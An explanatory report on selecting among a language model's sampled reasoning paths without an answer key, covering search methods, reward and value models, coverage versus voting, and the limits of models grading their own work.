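# Choosing among candidate reasoning paths of a language model when the right answer is unknown

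## Choosing one reasoning path among many without the answer

A large language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same problem can therefore follow different reasoning paths and reach different answers. Developers use this variation by having the model work through a problem step by step several times and keeping one of the results. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes selecting the best reasoning paths as the key idea behind spending more computation when the model answers, since the model itself stays unchanged.

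A researcher running a benchmark can mark every attempt against an answer key, but a person with a real question has no key and must rely on a substitute. This report calls that substitute a *selection signal*, meaning any number or ranking that helps to choose among attempts without the correct answer. It can come from the model's assessment of its own work, agreement among the attempts, a second model that checks solutions, or a program that runs a test. None of these is the same as correctness, and Ke and colleagues point out that even humans find it difficult to evaluate the quality of reasoning.

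### The reasoning tree

Take the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408. A model might open its solution in any of these ways:

- Split 24 into 20 and 4, which gives 17 × 20 + 17 × 4.
- Compute 17 × 25 and take away 17.
- Write down seventeen 24s and add them up one at a time.
- Remark that 17 is even, then split 24 into 20 and 4 as above.

The remark about 17 is false, but the split that follows it is correct. Each opening allows several second steps. After the split, the model may write 340 + 68 and reach 408, or mistakenly write 340 + 58 and reach 398. These possibilities form a *reasoning tree*, with the problem at the root, a branch for each possible next step, and a finished solution at each leaf. A *prefix* is an unfinished solution, from the problem up to some step. A *trajectory* is one complete path from the problem to a final answer, and the *candidate pool* is the set of trajectories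 from which one is chosen.

A program samples only part of the tree, because four continuations at each of ten steps would already give about a million leaves. Where a step ends is a matter of convention. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) ends a step at every line break, whereas *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ends it at a blank line.

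### Which prefix to extend and which trajectory to return

A signal can determine which prefix the model continues while solutions are incomplete, and which trajectory the system returns once they are complete. The main search procedures differ in how much they rely on each use.

Best-of-N samples N complete trajectories independently, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Because it chooses only once, at the end, an attempt that goes wrong in its first line still runs to completion and uses as much compute as any other.

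Beam search discards most prefixes before they become full solutions. The version in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) samples N first steps, scores them, keeps the best N/M, and samples M continuations of each, which brings the number back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps four prefixes each round. It repeats these rounds until the solutions end, then chooses among the finished solutions.

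Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which comes from programs for board games, keeps running statistics instead of a fixed shortlist. Each cycle walks down the tree to a promising prefix, adds new steps below it, estimates how good they are, and updates the averages of every prefix on the way back to the root. The estimate can come from a *rollout*, a completion sampled from the prefix to see where it leads, or from a learned score. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, give the standard rule for the walk: at each fork, take the step with the largest value of

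average result + c × √(log n / m),

where n counts the visits to the fork, m counts the visits to that step, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose that one step has an average of 0.6 after 80 visits and its rival 0.4 after 20, with c = 1. The sums are 0.84 and 0.88, so the program tries the weaker-looking step again because it knows less about it.

Practical systems often combine these procedures. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes designs in which every node is a complete solution and each edge rewrites one solution into another, so the goal is to find a good node rather than a good path.

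### Four things a score can mean

Two programs may both attach the number 0.8 to the same few lines of reasoning and mean different things by it.

The score may measure validity, meaning whether a step is correct given what comes before it. For example, starting with seventeen 24s is valid, but saying that 17 is even is not. A model trained to give each step such a score is called a *process reward model* (PRM), and people or other models can provide its training labels.

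It may instead concern the chance that this prefix will end in a correct answer. A model that estimates this chance is a *value model*. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) contrasts validity scores, which assess the steps already written, with values, which estimate whether the answer still to come will be correct.

A score for a finished solution usually estimates whether the final answer is right. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to make this estimate from sampled solutions, each labeled only by whether its final answer matched the answer key. Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer therefore gets the same label as sound reasoning.

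Finally, some signals only rank one candidate above another. Wei and colleagues cite LLaMA-Berry, a tree-search system for mathematics that ranks solutions with a model of pairwise preferences. Comparing candidates avoids having to set a scoring scale, but it doesn't reveal when both are wrong, and comparing every pair among ten candidates takes 45 judgements.

The literature uses *PRM* sometimes for a model of step correctness and sometimes for a value function, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes. "Correct step" also has competing definitions. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, and a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. By that rule, the opening with the false remark is correct because 408 can follow from it, though a teacher would mark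 it wrong. *GenPRM* (2025) reports the same discrepancy in real data, where many steps were incorrect even though some rollouts from them reached the right answer.

### Continuation value

The forward-looking quantity has an exact definition. The *continuation value* Q(z) of a prefix z is the expected correctness of a completion that the model samples from z. If correctness is simply 1 or 0, Q(z) is the probability of ending with the right answer. To estimate it, a program can sample some completions and, where the answer is known, count the share that are correct. For the multiplication problem, an imaginary model might have these values:

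| Opening | Valid? | Chance of this opening | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 24 into 20 and 4 | yes | 50% | 0.90 |
| 17 × 25, less 17 | yes | 20% | 0.80 |
| Add seventeen 24s | yes | 20% | 0.20 |
| False remark, then the split | no | 10% | 0.90 |

Repeated addition is valid but has a low value, because the model could make a mistake in any of the sixteen additions. The opening with the false remark has a high value despite being invalid, because nothing later depends on the remark. A wrong step can also have a high value if the model later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes such steps getting high rollout scores, as well as correct steps getting low scores because the model later fails.

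The value of the root is the accuracy of a single attempt. Here it is the average of the four values, weighted by how often the model chooses each opening: 0.45 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.74. Choosing repeated addition lowers the chance of success by 0.54, and choosing the plain split raises it by 0.16. Setlur and colleagues call this change *progress* and argue that a search should consider both progress and value. In one of their examples, a beam that ranks only by value keeps a step from a strong prefix that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and drops a step from a weaker prefix that raises it by 0.20.

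The value of an opening also depends on which model finishes the solution. A stronger model might almost always complete the sixteen additions correctly, which would raise the value of the same opening to 0.95. Setlur and colleagues conclude that rollouts don't help to tell good steps from bad ones if the model is very capable, because it succeeds from both, or very weak, because it fails from both.

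Rollouts take a lot of compute, but Yu and colleagues showed that a model can learn values without sampling extra completions from each prefix. They label every prefix of a training solution with the outcome of the whole solution, 1 or 0, and train the model to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and that label. If a prefix occurs in n training solutions and c of them end correctly, the prediction with the smallest squared error is c/n, the observed success rate. Long prefixes seldom repeat word for word, so the estimate depends on how well the model generalises from similar ones.

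Whether search should prefer value to validity depends on the purpose. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer, which counts against pruning by validity alone. But a reader who intends to rely on the argument as well as the answer needs valid steps, and a high value doesn't guarantee them. Hariri and colleagues show that continuation value is the ideal score when the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. But if the search gathers a pool of completions for a later vote or ranking, the worth of another completion depends on what the pool already contains.

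### Coverage as a ceiling

However good the signal, a method that must return a member of the pool cannot return a correct answer that the pool lacks. *Coverage*, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N trajectories is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and coverage is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

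If each path is independently correct with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of N = 10 paths is correct is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A path picked at random would be right only 30% of the time. A perfect scorer would reach 97%, and every real selector falls below that.

The formula holds for a single problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that it gives only an upper bound when applied to a benchmark's average success rate. Suppose a model solves half the problems 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for an average of 30%. Ten attempts then solve almost all of the easier half but only 40% of the harder half, or about 70% overall. Researchers therefore estimate coverage separately for each problem. The usual estimator, given in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), is the share of all possible k-attempt subsets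 of the n recorded attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. Putting the observed success rate into the simple formula instead gives a biased estimate.

Coverage also counts lucky guesses. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once in ten tries. This is not evidence of knowledge, and a selector would have no basis for telling the correct guess from the wrong ones.

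Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, raised one model's coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. Tests can identify the successful repairs in that set, but on tasks with no automatic check, the accuracy of voting and reward models levelled off beyond several hundred attempts. Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting accuracy on attempts that other researchers had released. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered essentially every problem in a sample of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, but its most common answer was correct on only 87%. The still smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 256 attempts at each of 500 harder problems, covered 88%, and its most common answer was correct on 45%.

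Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 attempts at each of 186 competition problems from two open models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. They then had a language model score each attempt separately, without the reference answer, and chose the highest-scoring attempt for each problem.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy after selection | Gap in points |
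|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.62% | 86.56% | 8.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.58% | 58.06% | 14.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.94% | 75.81% | 16.13 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.55% | 81.72% | 11.83 |

The system therefore returned a wrong solution on between 8% and 16% of the problems despite having a correct one in its pool. This can happen easily. Suppose the pool holds one correct attempt and nine wrong ones, and the scorer ranks the correct attempt above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If the nine comparisons were independent, the correct attempt would rank first with probability 0.9^9, or about 39%. A single wrong solution that scores higher than the correct one is enough to cause an error, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one, so accuracy can even fall as N grows.

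To compare selectors fairly, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures how much of the gap between plurality voting (returning the most frequent answer) and coverage each selector recovers. When voting scores 45% and coverage is 88%, a selector that scores 60% has recovered 15 of the 43 points, or about a third.

### Order within a problem

A score is *calibrated* if its values match how often answers are right, so that about 70% of all answers scored 0.7 are right. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a calibrated score that is useless for selection. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a score assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, but all the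 candidates for any one question tie. Conversely, a score that gives 0.02 to the right answer and 0.01 to each wrong one is badly calibrated but selects perfectly.

Picking the best candidate therefore depends on how well a score ranks the candidates within one problem. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured this by taking pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counting how often the right one had the higher score. Over nine models and four datasets, asking the model for a 0-or-1 verdict on its own answer gave the best calibration, with an average error of 0.005 after rescaling, but ordered only 52.2% of the pairs correctly. The probability that the model assigned to the verdict "1" had a larger calibration error, 0.030, but ordered 62.3% correctly. This probability also saved far more computation than the verdict when used to weight votes.

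The same split appears when the signal comes from inside the model. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations just before it answers. On trivia questions, the probe's calibration error was 0.015, against 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it could not. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it ranked the right one higher only about 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as plurality voting.

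Recalibration cannot fix this, because any rescaling that always maps a higher score to a higher score keeps the same order within each problem, so best-of-N returns the same trajectory. The size of the scores does matter for methods that add them, such as weighted voting, and for a system that must decide whether to answer at all.

### Lost branches and sound checks

Ranking errors do more harm during a search than at the end of one. If a scorer misranks a finished trajectory, a better scorer could still select it later, but if beam search drops a prefix, the model never generates the solutions that would have followed. Hariri and colleagues state that once a search has pruned every prefix that leads to a correct leaf, no later computation can recover that leaf. Small risks also accumulate. If only one line of reasoning leads to the answer, and the scorer retains it with probability 0.95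 at each of ten steps, it survives to the end about 60% of the time. MCTS can recover from such errors as long as it only postpones a weak-looking branch, but the budget may run out before the search returns to it.

Some pruning never discards a correct path. In Hariri and colleagues' terms, a partial check is *sound* for rejection if failing it proves that no completion of the prefix can be correct. Suppose the task is to make exactly 40 pence with three coins of 5, 10 or 20 pence, and the solver cannot take a coin back. After two 20s, any third coin brings the total to at least 45, so a program that checks for overshoot can discard the prefix with certainty. Passing the check does not prove that a correct completion exists. A first coin of 5 passes, although no two further coins can supply the remaining 35. Chess programs have long used this kind of safe pruning to skip lines of play that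 cannot change the choice of move.

Learned scores give no such guarantee. A value estimate of 0.01 means only that success looks unlikely. Even counting successful rollouts can mislead, since eight rollouts from a prefix with a true value of 0.1 will all fail 43% of the time. Sound checks are easiest to build for tasks with fixed rules and irreversible moves. They are scarce in ordinary written reasoning, where only the final answer counts, because a model can recover from its mistakes. When computing 17 × 24, for example, it can write 17 × 20 = 320, notice the error three lines later, and still finish with 408.

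## GPT-4 grading its own partial solutions in the Game of 24

The easiest way to score a prefix is to show the model its own unfinished solution and ask how promising it looks, which requires no training. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used this *self-evaluation* to steer a tree search, and was the first widely known experiment of its kind. It was run on GPT-4 in May 2023. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so the scores are outdated, but the design still shows what a search needs from a model that grades itself.

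Yao and colleagues' main task was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number exactly once. They took 1,362 games from a website that orders them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

### From 4, 9, 10 and 13 to 24

Every solution has three steps, because each step replaces two numbers with one. The search therefore only has to track the numbers that remain. With the input 4, 9, 10, 13, the search goes as follows.

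1. The program asks GPT-4 to propose possible next steps. Among them might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10; 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13; and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. A separate prompt shows GPT-4 each set of remaining numbers and asks whether it can reach 24. GPT-4 tries a few combinations and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times for each set, turns the grades into numbers and combines them.
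3. The program keeps the *b* sets with the best grades, drops the others, and returns to the first step.

The first two openings can both reach 24, but the third, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, cannot. If GPT-4 grades the third correctly, the search drops it. From 4, 4 and 10, GPT-4 can then propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and finish with 4 × 6 = 24. The procedure is a beam search with beam width *b*.

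The grading prompt encourages GPT-4 to use a quick trial to show that a set of numbers can reach 24, as when 5, 5 and 14 add up to it, or common sense to rule a set out, as when 1, 2 and 3 are too small. A set that neither method settles is graded "maybe" and remains a candidate.

Yao and colleagues compared the search with several simpler methods. In one of these, *chain of thought*, the model writes out its intermediate equations before the answer.

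| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Plurality vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Up to ten revisions, with true feedback on each error | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, picked with knowledge of the answer | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains, picked with knowledge of the answer | 49% |
| Tree search, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree search, b = 5 | 74% |

The 49% is the share of games in which at least one of 100 independent chains was correct, so no method of choosing among those chains could exceed it. The tree search did better because its grades changed which solutions GPT-4 wrote. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first equation, and a chain that opens with 4 + 9 cannot undo that step. The search continues from other openings instead. It generated about 5,500 tokens per game, compared with 6,700 for 100 chains, but cost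 $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47.

### Why the game suits a self-grader

After two steps, only two numbers remain. They can combine in at most six ways, so grading them is nearly the same task as finishing the puzzle. Three remaining numbers allow up to 108 calculations, because there are three pairs to start with, six ways to combine each pair, and six ways to combine the result with the third number. GPT-4 tries only a few of these, but that is often enough to find a solution or to see that the numbers are far too large or small.

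The player also knows the target is 24 and can check whether an expression equals it, whereas a student working on an ordinary word problem doesn't know which number to aim for. A short program could grade every set without error by trying all 108 calculations, so GPT-4's grades took the place of an exact check that already existed.

The method helped much less on other kinds of question. Yao and colleagues tried a simplified version, in which GPT-4 voted on plans and then on solutions. On 100 GSM8K school math problems, it scored 90%, against 86% for a single chain of thought. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions mostly require general knowledge, and a search over reasoning steps can't supply facts that the model lacks. On 100 of these questions, the simplified version scored 83%, against 82% for a single chain.

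### Solvable crosswords that the grader ruled out

The same paper includes a harder test of pruning, in which GPT-4 had to fill 20 five-by-five crosswords with ten clues each. The search tried the most promising word first and backed up when it reached a dead end. To detect dead ends, GPT-4 checked each unfilled clue against the letters already in place. If it judged any clue impossible to fill, the program abandoned that partial solution and everything that would have built on it. For example, no word meaning "to heap" fits the pattern T, M, blank, S, blank.

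This search got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles, while a single chain of thought got 15.6% of the words. But the grader sometimes rejected entirely correct boards. One contained "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda".

When Yao and colleagues then switched pruning off, the search found correct solutions to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. But it returned only one of the four, and its share of correct words fell to 41.5%. The grader therefore helped on balance, even though it discarded solvable puzzles. The pruned search also lost solutions when choosing its final board. When the researchers used the answer key to pick the best board it had visited, the number of solved puzzles rose from four to seven.

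### How accurate the judge has to be

Yao and colleagues expected that grades would only need to be roughly right. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how rough they can be. A programming model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for questions in plain English, 400 from a collection called Spider and 300 from a harder one called Bird. It also wrote short Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. The researchers compared three ways of using a judge's scores:

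- Re-ranking is best-of-N with five complete programs.
- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one clause or line at a time. It completes each partial program with rollouts and gives a new step the highest score that any of its completions receives.

The first experiment controlled the judge's accuracy by replacing it with a simulation that knew the correct results. The simulated judge returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods when τ was 0.8 or lower, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake them. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

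Using the highest score probably contributes to this threshold, because one mistaken high score can make a hopeless partial program look promising, and each completion scored is another chance for that mistake. Suppose the judge scores five wrong completions of a hopeless partial program. If each score is right 80% of the time, the probability that at least one completion gets a high score is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. At 90% accuracy, it is still 41%.

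Even with a perfect judge (τ = 1), tree search did not always have a large advantage over re-ranking. It solved 76.2% of the Spider questions, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking, but its leads on Bird and GSM8K were not statistically significant. The 90% figure is therefore a rough threshold for one generator and one kind of search.

Most real judges of the time fell short of it. Given a right and a wrong program for the same task, CodeLlama-13B scored the right one higher in 58% of the Spider pairs, 49% of the Bird pairs and 62% of the GSM8K pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 77%, 76% and 94%, but it was too expensive for the full search experiments. GPT-3.5 reached 90% on Spider and 89% on Bird when Chen, White and colleagues also showed it each program's output. Tree search still did only about as well as re-ranking, scoring 66.0% against 67.0% on Spider and 22.7% against 22.3% on Bird.

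One likely reason is that the simulated judge made its mistakes at random, whereas a real judge that overrates a wrong partial query tends to overrate its continuations too. In the failures the researchers examined, a high score for a wrong partial program led the search to keep extending it and explore almost nothing else.

### Larger generators and larger judges

In the Game of 24, using a stronger model as the grader helped, but using one to propose steps helped more. Yao and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as the grader lowered the success rate from 74% to 64%, while replacing it as the proposer lowered the rate to 31%.

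Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller comparison in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, using open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements.

| Generator | Judge | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
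|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 1.29% | 20.50% |
| 8B | 70B | 1.85% | 21.33% |
| 70B | 8B | 33.38% | 52.00% |
| 70B | 70B | 33.76% | 52.00% |

A larger generator improved results far more than a larger judge, which made almost no difference. With the small generator, the search did worse in the Game of 24 than a single direct answer, which succeeded 2.28% of the time. The researchers recommend pairing a large generator with a small judge to save computation.

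The same experiment shows a limit to that advice. When a model of only 2 billion parameters judged the 70B generator's steps, success in the Game of 24 was 10.76%, about the same as the generator achieved with a plain chain of thought. Replacing that judge with the 8B one tripled the success rate. With simulated judges, success rose with the judge's accuracy for every generator. A more accurate judge would therefore have helped, but a larger Llama model wasn't noticeably more accurate.

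### Self-checking against exact checkers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge complete solutions instead of partial ones. GPT-4 proposed an answer, checked it in response to a second prompt, and received any criticism before its next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's check with a program that accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one.

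They used the same 100 games as Yao and colleagues, and 100 problems in each of three other tasks. In graph colouring, linked points must get different colours. In Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of objects and actions disguised.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, points out first error | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts |
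|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score in three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so the loop discarded good answers and went on to worse ones. Stechly and colleagues argue that most of the benefit of such loops comes from repeated guessing with a reliable checker, and the results in the last column largely support this. However, feedback about the error also helped in the Game of 24 and in Blocksworld.

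In the Game of 24, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 10.4% of incorrect expressions and wrongly rejected 20.7% of correct ones. Because correct guesses were rare, its verdicts were less reliable than these error rates suggest. At a 5% success rate, 50 of 1,000 guesses are right, and GPT-4 accepts about 40 of them. It also accepts about 99 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 29% of the answers it accepts are correct. The actual loop of criticism and new attempts did even worse, perhaps because GPT-4's criticisms often contained errors that misled the next attempt.

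The result differs from the 74% in *Tree of Thoughts* largely because grading errors did more damage in Stechly and colleagues' loop, where a single false acceptance ended the run. In the tree search, GPT-4 graded sets of two or three remaining numbers, and a wrong grade only moved a set up or down a ranking from which the search kept the top five.

Self-evaluation also worked poorly as a source of training labels. In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier called Tree-PLV on pairs of alternative steps. To decide which step in each pair was better, they sampled eight completions from each step and counted how many reached the known answer, keeping only pairs whose counts differed by at least three. For comparison, they trained another verifier on trees in which the model's own evaluation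 supplied the rewards. This second verifier was clearly worse at choosing among finished solutions on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, with every generator they tried.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of self-evaluation, because the self-evaluated trees also came from a different search procedure. Still, it suggests developers should base training labels on real outcomes wherever they have an answer key.

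### Reasoning models checking their own answers

Since 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to work at length before answering. These models solve far more problems, but they gain little from checking their own finished answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, 73% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 13 points. If the verifier accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, the gain is zero.

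Models gained least from verifying their own answers, more when another model in the same family verified them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from verifying their own answers. Lu and colleagues could compare Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training. The training made these models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but also better at judging answers from other families.

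The researchers suspect that these models do most of their checking before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model's own checks have already missed any error that remains, so another check of the same kind is unlikely to find it.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports how two systems judged their own solutions to 500 MATH problems. The one built on Llama-3.1-70B solved 385 correctly and accepted all of them, but it also accepted 100 of its 115 wrong solutions. The one built on the 8B model solved 295 correctly and accepted 266 of them, along with 70 of its 205 wrong solutions. By Lu and colleagues' measure, checking itself gained the small model 20 points and the large model 2. In both cases, about 79% of the accepted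 answers were correct. The large model isn't necessarily a worse judge, however, since the problems it gets wrong are presumably harder.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models verified their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and that they also became good at assessing another model's solutions. Models are therefore poor at self-verification partly because of what developers have trained them to do.

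### Judges that share the solver's misconceptions

Yao and colleagues sampled each grade three times. This averages out slips, which a second look will often catch, but it doesn't correct a misconception. Suppose a model counts 1 as a prime number. When asked how many primes there are below 10, it lists 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 and answers five instead of four. When asked to check that answer three times, it goes through the same list and approves the answer each time.

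In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. To separate leniency from shared error, the researchers gave every model the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each solver's errors were, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

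Hiding the proposed answer hardly helped, as models that solved the question again without seeing their first answer repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Repeated feedback didn't help much either. After five rounds of self-correction, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval. These models were small and the kind of question was unusually hard, and Jin and colleagues found much lower false acceptance rates on general images.

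The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Lu and colleagues' results support this, but the more a judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted, even when the two models came from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that such resemblance is common. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Some of this agreement must come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, but the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, shared mistakes counted as correct, which inflated the scores of models less accurate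 than the one used for marking.

Adding more judges runs into the same difficulty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula shows what this costs. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which is the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The researchers recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share.

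Jin and colleagues tried to make a single model's check more independent by narrowing the question. The model first answers again without being shown its original answer. If the two answers disagree, for instance about whether a shadow lies in the left or the right lung, a fresh run of the model is given only the image and a neutral question about that detail. The result determines whether the original answer stands. In their first trial, this withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the correct ones. When the second answer repeated the first mistake, there was no disagreement to examine.

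## Voting and confidence when nothing can check the answer

Most questions have no exact checker, and a model's grades for its own work are unreliable, as GPT-4's were in the crosswords. Two other signals take almost no computation: how many attempts agree on an answer, and how much probability the model gave to each token it wrote.

### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem from two Llama 3 models. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising across that range, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in attempts. The models and their scores are long outdated.

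When a program can check the result, higher coverage means more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, the rise from 15.9% to 56% described earlier put DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct ahead of the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Five attempts by this model solved 29.6% of the tasks and cost about a fifth as much as one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. These figures count a task as solved if an attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, and a developer facing a new bug may not have such tests.

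The MATH problems have no such check. On 128 of them, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by plurality vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the best result from any of the three methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The rare right answers mostly came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. A better selector would therefore have had validly reasoned solutions to find.

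### Where a vote converges

For each answer a, plurality voting computes

V(a) = the number of attempts whose final answer is a,

and returns the answer with the largest count. Attempts without a readable answer don't vote. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the vote settles at the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

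Suppose 30% of attempts give the right answer and seven wrong answers get 10% each. In 100 attempts, the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong answer about 10. The vote is then correct more than 99% of the time, even though most attempts are wrong.

Now suppose that 30% of attempts are still right, but 40% share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered across other answers. A single attempt is right 30% of the time. Voting becomes less accurate as attempts are added, and is right only about 10% of the time with 100 attempts and less than 0.01% of the time with 1,000.

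*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) calculates how much the spread of wrong answers affects a small vote. Its example has 16 attempts, of which on average 30% are right, 10% are unreadable and 60% are wrong. If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the vote is correct 7.4% of the time. This rises to 88.7% if each wrong attempt is equally likely to give any of 32 wrong answers, even though the model is right just as often.

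Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this share the *modal ceiling*. In one set of recorded attempts, the model answered only 20% of the problems correctly more than half the time, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. Li and Li checked the ceiling on the samples that Brown and colleagues had released for MATH:

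| Attempts | 8B coverage | 8B vote | 70B coverage | 70B vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66.4% | 38.8% | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| 64 | 78.8% | 42.0% | 89.1% | 60.7% |
| 256 | 87.0% | 43.1% | 93.1% | 61.0% |
| 1,024 | 91.6% | 43.2% | 95.2% | 60.4% |

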